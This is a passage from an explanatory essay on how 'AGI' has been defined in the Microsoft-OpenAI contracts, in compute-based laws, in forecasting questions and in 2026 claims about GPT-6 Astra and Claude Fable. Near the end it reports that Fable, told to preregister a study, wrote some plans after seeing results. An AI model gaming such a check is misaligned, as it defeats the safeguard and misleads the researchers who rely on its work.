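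In these reports, $100 billion in profit was a necessary condition for AGI, although commentators mocked it as the whole definition. An advertising system that earned that much would not have qualified if it could only place advertisements. The reported test's weakness was that it could exclude a system that did nearly every job better than people. If three rivals had equally good systems, competition could push prices down to the cost of running them, and the system would earn too little to qualify.

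The test made more sense as a way of dividing money. It kept OpenAI from ending the arrangement until it had a system that could earn enough to pay its early investors everything it had promised them. That could have taken a long time, since OpenAI was losing money and, The Decoder noted, did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The test also gave a say in the decision to Microsoft, which had every reason to be slow. Wired reported in June 2025, in *OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations*, that Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had met the profit test, while the board could still declare AGI under the Charter's definition by itself.

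The threshold in a test of this kind may also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In a January 2023 memo that came out at the trial, Microsoft's president projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. According to GeekWire's report of the testimony, a footnote showed the return increasing by 20% a year from 2025. If the investors' maximum in the AGI test rose at the same rate, a $100 billion threshold would become $207 billion in four years, and a system that qualified as AGI at the start could fail to qualify at the end without getting any worse.

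The reports also disagree about what depended on the 2023 test. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That is hard to reconcile with GeekWire's account, in which a declaration would have ended Microsoft's access. The 2019 exhibit does not settle the matter, because it predates the 2023 test.

### A panel without published criteria

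In 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its profit-limited company into a more ordinary one, but it needed Microsoft's consent. GeekWire found that a large investment led by Japan's SoftBank also depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year. Microsoft therefore had leverage just as the AGI clause was beginning to look like a danger to it, and the two companies renegotiated the clause along with the rest of their agreement.

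OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the new terms on October 28. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models made after AGI. Three other things still depended on the term:

- **Revenue sharing.** OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
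- **Research secrets.** Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- **Exclusive sales.** Until AGI, other companies that wanted to build OpenAI's models into their own software could get them only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

The panel removed the oddest feature of the 2019 contract, which was that one side judged its own claim. But Ars Technica noted, in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. OpenAI's summary neither defines AGI nor includes the company's own five-level scale. A panel is a reasonable way to apply a vague standard, as a jury applies "reasonable care," but this panel would have had no earlier decisions to draw on, while a jury has centuries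 of them.

OpenAI now had a clear financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft had the opposite interest. Quartz reported that, according to a CNBC source, OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft was 20%. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion. At that revenue, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI about $4 billion for each year earlier it came, and more as revenue grew, although the agreement also spread the payments over a longer period. Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, argued that the new structure and deal put OpenAI under more pressure than before to reach AGI, while people still disagreed about what AGI would look like.

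One provision suggests that the companies did not trust the term even then. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone, but if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies used computing power as a proxy here because it can be measured while a model is in training, unlike whether the model is AGI or is on its way to becoming AGI.

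Four months later OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it had not changed. Nobody outside the two companies could check this. The only definition that later became public dated from 2019, before the reported profit test.

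### A date and a cap

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's license still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. The published summary does not mention AGI or the panel.

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended, and so did Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. Both inferred this from a summary, since the amendment itself is unpublished, but the summary is hard to read any other way. If the payments end on a fixed date or at a fixed total, nobody needs to know whether AGI has arrived to calculate them.

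The clause ended for commercial reasons, not because of progress in AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports, citing The Information, that the trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach its Azure contract. The amendment let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and got payments that a declaration of AGI could no longer stop. GeekWire, also citing The Information, reported that these payments are capped at $38 billion in total. At $4 billion a year, OpenAI would not reach the cap by 2030, but at $10 billion a year, a fifth of $50 billion in revenue, it would reach it in less than four years.

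| Agreement | Who decided | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (contract published as an exhibit) | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's access to later technology |
| 2023 (reported only) | Microsoft had to approve | Able to earn early investors about $100 billion | Reports conflict |
| October 2025 (summary published) | OpenAI declared, a panel verified | Not published | Revenue share, research secrets, exclusive sales |
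| April 2026 (summary published) | Nobody | None | Nothing in the published terms |

OpenAI's early statements promised that the clause would keep AGI out of commercial hands, but OpenAI traded that protection away before anyone had to use it. The clause was effective as a bargaining chip. GeekWire says it "loomed over the partnership," and Microsoft used its own leverage in 2025 to weaken it. The right to declare AGI was valuable to OpenAI partly because nobody could be sure that a declaration would be wrong. The same uncertainty made the right a poor basis for dividing billions of dollars, and at each renegotiation the companies relied more on a profit figure, a panel or a date.

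In the term's defense, long contracts often start with loose language and become more specific as events come closer, as happened here. But the companies could have made the meaning of AGI more specific, for example by naming a set of tests or publishing the panel's criteria. Instead, they changed the contract so that it no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached. While the clause was in force, an OpenAI executive's claim that the company had reached AGI could have become evidence in a dispute with its largest investor. Because of that change, such a claim has carried much less risk for the company since April 2026.

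### A trial about AGI that did not need the word

Musk's lawsuit seemed likely to force a court to define AGI, because the case was about OpenAI's mission, which mentions AGI. In its own defense, OpenAI (2025) gave yet another definition in an April 2025 court filing, "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans." This definition omits "most," "economically valuable" and "autonomous," and taken literally it covers a chess computer.

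The term's looseness did no harm in the trial. The Information observed that AGI was a constant presence there but was not discussed directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case," and she kept both sides from going into detail about the dangers of AGI. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI had broken promises about a charity's money. If a charity promises to spend its funds on curing cancer and its directors spend them on yachts, a court can find against the directors without deciding which diseases count as cancer.

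### Laws that count operations

Legislators who want to regulate powerful AI have the same problem that Microsoft and OpenAI had, but they cannot renegotiate privately. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with it by regulating "general-purpose AI models," which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not refer to human ability, so a model that is mediocre at everything can qualify.

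"Significant generality" is vague as well, so the European Commission added a numerical threshold. Its guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much computing its training took. The Act itself sets a second threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

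California and New York have passed laws regulating "frontier" developers, meaning those at the leading edge of the field. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a legal summary published by Mondaq in April 2026.

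Such thresholds are easy to apply. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of words or word fragments it reads. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion fragments needs about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 calculations.

It is slightly above the European threshold for systemic risk and well below the Californian one. The developer can work this out before training begins, and two engineers would get roughly the same result even if they were at odds. Developers can't calculate in advance whether a system "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," and engineers wouldn't agree as closely on the answer.

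Computing is easy to measure, but it is only an indirect sign of what a model can do. If developers learn to get the same ability from half the computing, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 calculations may be more capable than an older one above the European threshold, yet the presumption does not cover it. To allow for this, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold or use other evidence to designate a model below it. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not in fact dangerous. Officials can thus apply the number in ordinary cases and use their judgment in the rest, roughly as police can enforce a speed limit alongside a law against dangerous driving.

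The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gives US federal law a general definition of artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set, which includes spam filters. There appears to be no general federal definition of AGI, and no federal statute that makes a duty, right or penalty depend on whether a system is AGI. Congress has used the term in the defense authorization act for 2026, which directs the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI. The committee can study AGI without a precise definition, but a law about AGI would be harder to enforce without one.

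The White House used stronger language in September 2026 but did not make stronger demands. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence." The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to reports that month by the Associated Press and Forbes. A company can hire an auditor whether or not it has built a superintelligent machine, so these commitments do not seem to require a definition of superintelligence. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding," according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Though vague, the term "Super Intelligence" can still identify the worry that brought the signatories together.

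### Two questions, 69 years apart

A forecast has to be more exact than an agreement, because someone must eventually be able to check whether it was right. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, avoided "AGI" and defined the milestones it asked about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in late 2023. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation.

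The two events are nearly identical. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and respondents to both were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Yet in the combined forecasts, high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while full automation of labor did not reach 50% until 2116.

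The earlier questions may explain part of the gap. Researchers who estimated when full automation would arrive had first considered particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and had named one they expected to be among the last automated, so they had a hard-to-automate job in mind when they gave their estimate. Those who estimated when machines could do "every task" had no such list and may have imagined a single very capable machine.

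If each of 100 occupations has a 99% chance of being automatable by a certain year, and these chances are independent, the chance that all 100 are automatable by then is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. Someone who goes through occupations one at a time will notice how much the last few matter. The same reasoning should put "every task" later than "every occupation," because there are many more tasks than occupations. The researchers put it 69 years earlier, so they cannot have been reasoning consistently about both. Grace and colleagues had no firm explanation for the gap and thought that, if the two questions describe the same event, the wording must have caused it.

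The gap was much smaller between the early dates. The forecasts gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a difference of ten years, compared with 69 years between the middle dates. The wording therefore mattered most when researchers considered the slowest cases.

Both questions had a clear definition, which removed some of the ambiguity, but readers still imagined different things. That is a problem for people who think a clear definition would fix what is wrong with "AGI."

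### Model cars, Atari games and a vote

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and score forecasts, uses concrete tests for its two well-known questions about general AI. As of July 26, 2026, its community forecast a "weakly general" system in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Each forecast combined the views of more than 1,700 people.

To count as weakly general, a single unified system must pass four tests. It must win a particular kind of Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person. It must answer questions that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. And it must learn to explore all 24 rooms of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari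 game, in less than 100 hours of play.

Each requirement looked sensible when the question opened in 2020, but several look odd now. Leading models can do the mathematics, but their developers rarely publish a full list of training material, so an outsider cannot easily confirm that a model has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. No company earns anything by showing that its chatbot can learn an old Atari game. A forecast of August 2028 is therefore partly a forecast of when someone will choose to run the tests and how strictly Metaculus will apply its rules, so the date may move by a year without any change in AI.

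To count as the "first general AI system", a system must pass a longer Turing test, solve harder programming problems and answer exam questions from many subjects. It must also use a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. That requirement alone could account for much of the four years between the forecasts. Google DeepMind and METR leave physical work out of their definitions of AGI, so a system could meet both definitions and still fail to meet this question's criteria because it lacked a capable robot.

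The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks whether most members of its own expert panel will agree that AGI exists. It gives the panel a demanding standard, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, in 2047.

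Readers can easily overlook that condition. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%), and would not reach an even chance until some years later. The AI Impacts and Metaculus dates do not have that condition.

| Question | What settles it | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
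| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, including an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Harder tests, including a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |

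The year 2047 appears twice in the table, but for different events. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were predicting an event that included physical tasks, while the superforecasters were not. A newspaper could mistakenly report that two independent studies agree on when AGI will arrive.

Of these questions, only the institute's depends on people applying the word "AGI" themselves. Unlike the Atari game, panelists can ignore a test that has become irrelevant and notice an ability that nobody thought to list. But the answer then depends on the panelists as well as the machines. If experts raise their standards each time AI improves, agreement will come late, and a forecaster who was right about the technology could be wrong about the vote. Microsoft and OpenAI took a similar risk with their panel in 2025, with billions of dollars at stake, whereas a disputed verdict in a forecasting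 study can hurt only a forecaster's score.

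## Has AGI already arrived?

A panel of experts can settle a forecast about AGI by voting, but the vote does not show whether those who voted no had seen different evidence or only used the term differently. The same doubt applies to every claim since 2023 that AGI already exists. The two sides sometimes expect different things of the same machine, and sometimes would describe it identically but disagree about whether to call it AGI.

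### A test that bans the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers explains how to tell these cases apart, beginning with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it. People who argue about whether he goes around the squirrel agree on how both of them moved and disagree only about what "go around" means. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what words mean.

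Verbal disputes are hard to spot when a word has no clear definition, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require one. Applied to AGI, it has three steps:

1. Nobody may use "AGI" or a close synonym such as "human-level AI."
2. The parties look for a sentence in the remaining words that they still disagree about. It has to matter to the original argument, so that agreeing on it would lead them to agree about AGI too.
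3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If they find none, it was only about the word.

The test can fail when a word is so basic that no other words can express the disagreement. "Good" might be such a word in a language with no other moral terms. "AGI" is not that basic, since people often define it in other words.

Suppose two people argue about whether the invented system that beats most professionals at 70% of short computer tasks is AGI. One counts all tasks equally and says it is, while the other weights them by value and says it isn't. If neither could use the word "AGI," they would have nothing left to argue about, because they agree about everything the system can do. A third person thinks the system scored 70% only because its developers trained it on the answers. She disagrees with both of them about a fact, so they would still disagree with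 her without the word.

The first prominent claims of AGI in language models led mostly to arguments over the word. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. That October, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, argued that AGI was already here. They compared language models to ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was general-purpose even though later machines far surpassed it. Both they and their critics accepted that the models made things up and failed at simple reasoning, but they disagreed about whether a machine with such faults should be called AGI. There was also a factual dispute about which problems GPT-4 had solved and which it had seen before, which outsiders could not settle because OpenAI had not published the model's training data.

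### The Nature comment

In February 2026, *Nature* published a longer case for the same conclusion by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." According to Johnson, they required breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. They did not require perfection, mastery of every task, humanlike thinking, or superhuman abilities.

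Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and his colleagues conceding that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary." They relied instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. This approach works well for a machine that resembles people in most respects. Language models resemble people in the range of subjects they can discuss but not in how they learn or what they remember, so someone still has to decide which resemblances count.

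Chen and his colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Another team at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his colleagues argued that the best models had reached the expert tier, and that machines should not have to reach the superhuman tier when so few people could.

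They also answered a long list of objections. Chalmers's test gives different results for different objections:

| Objection | Answer from Chen and his colleagues | What remains without the word "AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Models confidently state falsehoods | People have false memories and biases too | How often models are wrong, and whether anyone can tell when |
| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | Whether models learn in a different way; both sides accept that they need more data |
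| Models form no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when someone asked | Nothing, since both sides accept the fact |
| Models have no bodies | People would call an alien on the radio intelligent | Which tasks a machine can do without a body |
| Models have no model of the world | They need only predict what would happen if things were different | How well they make such predictions |

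Chen and his colleagues' answer about bodies drew two good replies at Daily Nous, a philosophy news site. Daniel Story pointed out that they define AGI by what humans can do, yet accuse critics of bias toward humans for mentioning abilities that involve movement. Will Conner argued that the usual worry is about feedback, since a generally intelligent system may have to act, see what happens and adapt. On his view, an alien on the radio could be intelligent without being able to do this across many domains. *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI." This matters because a model could be generally intelligent by Chen's standard and still fall short of the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

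Kenny Easwaran, another commenter, questioned the starting assumption that humans have general intelligence at all, which he thought was the important step. LeCun holds that humans do not have it, a view that Chen and his colleagues call coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI. In another comment, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that no amount of good output would show that a system is intelligent, because a huge look-up table could contain a suitable reply to every possible message and pass any typed test without being intelligent.

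Nobody could build such a table. Messages of 100 characters, written with 30 symbols, can take 30^100 forms, which is more than 10^147, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Language models fit in a data center, so they must produce replies in a way that needs far less storage than a table. Maudlin accepts this but thinks the example still shows that output alone does not prove intelligence, and that how a machine was made is relevant evidence. He writes that someone can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations.

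Banning the word "AGI" does not end Maudlin's dispute with Chen, because they can continue it with the word "intelligence." If they ban that too, they can still ask the factual question of whether models solve problems the way people do, but the answer matters only to Maudlin's argument. Chen and his colleagues think that intelligence need not work as it does in humans, so they could keep their conclusion even if models work quite differently. The dispute is therefore partly about what "intelligence" means.

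The most detailed reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. In the paper, which expands on their response in *Nature*, they argue that the comment confuses success on tests with intelligence. Developers can train models on material that closely resembles the tests, and such models may do worse on real work that differs only slightly. They also describe an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when evidence about a source was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models gave confident verdicts.

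Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing on economics and history. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this is weak evidence about capability, because a capable technology can take decades to spread. They also accuse Chen and his colleagues of weakening a term that originally required flexible performance in new situations, and they treat economic definitions as a recent departure. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about work in industry and the military.

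The two sides would still disagree about how well models handle problems unlike those in their training if they stopped using the word "AGI." That dispute is factual and important. Their dispute over goals is verbal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues list the lack of persistent goals as a failing, while Chen and colleagues agree that models lack independent goals but do not think intelligence requires them.

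### Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a first group of business users on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." He predicted that people will look back and date AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model, according to *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying more plainly, "I think we're there," though he left it to readers to decide.

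A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, since the clause with Microsoft had ended in April, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept." In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) takes this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use freely. Chalmers notes that verbal questions matter when a contract depends on the answer, but the Microsoft contract no longer depended on this one. The claim that AGI has arrived is also almost impossible to refute if each reader may judge it by a personal standard.

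Two days before the launch, Sam Altman had dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, according to Information Age. Sources' *Trailer* gives the episode's release date as September 1, and Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* lists reaching AGI among its topics. But Altman also told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters," which he called "a very AGI-like thing," according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

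Although one welcomed the AGI era and the other dismissed the term, Altman and Brockman were describing the same product, and nothing in their remarks suggests that they disagree about what Astra can do. Altman's comment to customers is more useful because part of it still makes sense when the term "AGI" is banned. Scientists and engineers don't have to decide what AGI is to investigate whether Astra invents things that matter.

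People can also agree on a sentence but mean different things by it, which Chalmers calls verbal agreement. Brockman and Chen both say that AGI exists, but Chen and his colleagues said so seven months before Astra. Their standard is the general competence of an individual person, whereas OpenAI's definition, as Constantin gives it, requires systems that are generally smarter than humans. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, but those three words don't show which standard he meant.

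Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra could not. Comparing Astra with a child would test this prediction, but it might not settle his disagreement with Brockman. Brockman could accept that Astra fails at a few things an eight-year-old can do and still call it generally smarter than humans. They would then be disagreeing about Walsh's requirement that AGI match all human cognitive abilities.

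Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI either, because the term has no definition or measurement stable enough to judge by. Her argument is a good reason to withhold judgment, but it is an equally good reason not to deny confidently that Astra has achieved AGI.

### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Brockman also pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the third in the ARC series of tests inspired by Chollet's measure of learning. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, on the same set of games.

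A language model cannot play a game by itself. Another program has to describe the screen to it, pass its moves to the game, and determine how much of its earlier work it can use on the next turn. Researchers call this program a test harness. ARC Prize used two:

- The **Standard harness** is the same for every company's models. It carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write for itself.
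- The **Provider Adapter harness** uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses a long history to make it fit.

A detective offers a rough comparison. Under the Standard harness, he forgets the case every night and has only his notebook in the morning. Under the Provider Adapter harness, he also keeps yesterday's train of thought. ARC Prize published Astra's scores at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

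| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different settings. The gap is larger when both use the "high" setting, where Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even at the lowest setting, Astra did better with the Provider Adapter than it did at any setting with the Standard harness. This suggests its main difficulty under the Standard harness was keeping track of its own work rather than understanding the games.

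In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, an eightfold increase.

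Which harness is fairer depends on the question. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the Provider Adapter is in one way closer to how a person plays. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Choosing between them resembles the earlier argument over whether a workaround for missing memory should count. Nobody disputes either score, so two people can agree on what Astra did even if one calls it AGI because of the 99.9% and the other refuses to because of the 62.7%.

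Astra also learned efficiently. About 500 members of the public had tried the games, and ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. This is a demanding comparison because it excludes the people who gave up. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected humans to remain more efficient.

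ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI," and its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not enough evidence to do so. Greg Kamradt, also of ARC Prize, called Astra a "meaningful step change" on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. These positions are consistent because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, while its games have fixed rules and clear goals. A perfect score on the games does not settle the factual question of whether Astra would learn as quickly where the rules change and nobody has set a goal. Walsh similarly said that the test measures only part of AGI.

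Marcus and his coauthors wrote their reply before Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken one part of their case. They argued that high scores often show little about how a model handles novelty, but ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test novelty. Their concern about real work is harder to dismiss, because the benchmark's games leave out most of what makes real work difficult.

### "Jagged AGI"

By late November, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. Anthropic also had a new model, Claude Fable 5.2. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, used it before its launch and wrote in One Useful Thing that it was "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI." He defined AGI as AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people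 can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and he acknowledged that it also excludes most actual jobs, because computer work is only part of them.

Mollick gave Fable several large tasks. On its first attempt, it turned a small programmable keyboard into a game console with six games, although he knew of no public instructions for doing so. He then asked it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and proposed a service to tell equipment sellers about upcoming local water and park projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before the business opened, so nobody knows whether Fable could have run it.

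The 20-minute limit shows why it matters whether a system notices its own mistakes. Suppose the business requires 200 decisions a month and Fable gets two of them wrong. If it flags those two, the owner can spend ten minutes on each. If it cannot identify them, he has to check all 200, at six seconds each. The error rate is 1% in both cases, but he could realistically leave the business to Fable only in the first.

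In Mollick's other trials, Fable often missed flaws in its own work. He asked it to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's famously hard 1941 literature course. Fable covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major factual errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without checking what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

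To test open-ended research, Mollick asked Fable to find an unsolved question in his field and write a paper on it. Fable studied what happened when governments changed the fee for registering a company. Registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no comparable change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

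But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable responded to every criticism by adding analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also told it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method in advance so that researchers cannot later pick whichever one gives the best result. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results, which defeats the purpose. No human has fully checked the findings. One Useful Thing is good evidence of what Fable can produce when an expert directs it, but not of how often it succeeds, because Mollick chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself.

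Reports on GPT-6.2 Astra describe a similar pattern. Mowshowitz credits it with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom," because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. One user said it finished a mathematics project after two months of work with another model. But nobody loved it at Every, a company whose staff of about 30 try new models on their own work. They found that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. These reactions are not a random sample, but a single average score would hide the contrast between them.

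### Which disagreements are about facts?

Chen and his colleagues could accept everything Mollick found and still call Fable AGI, because they compare it with people in general, and many intelligent people write papers that are too long. Mollick says "almost" because he compares it with experts. More testing would not end this disagreement, because it is only about the label. The same is true of the disputes over whether AGI needs goals of its own, whether it must do everything an eight-year-old can, and whether it arrived in February or September.

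Disagreements about reliability are partly factual. Chen and Marcus could measure how many errors a system makes, though they would still have to decide how many a generally intelligent system may make. thezvi reports that the best model in November scored 82% on a web browsing test by the company Browser Use, one point more than its predecessor. Web browsing is among the easiest kinds of computer work to check. It is harder to measure how often a model makes an undetected mistake in a project that lasts for weeks, but an employer would learn more from that figure.

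Whether a system is capable of continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience, is also a factual question. Astra learned the ARC games faster than most people, but each game is short. Neither score shows whether it could get better at a job over six months. An employer could test this by giving the same model the same kind of work for six months and comparing its results in the first and last months.

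Judgment is the hardest to classify. Some failures of judgment are objective, such as writing a plan after seeing the results it was supposed to precede. Others depend on what the user wanted and how clearly they said so. When Fable built its joyless course, Mollick was not sure whether the cause was a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his own failure to explain what he wanted. One test would be to give the same instructions to several human experts. If they also produced joyless courses, the problem was probably the instructions.

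## How did AGI come to stand for the singularity?

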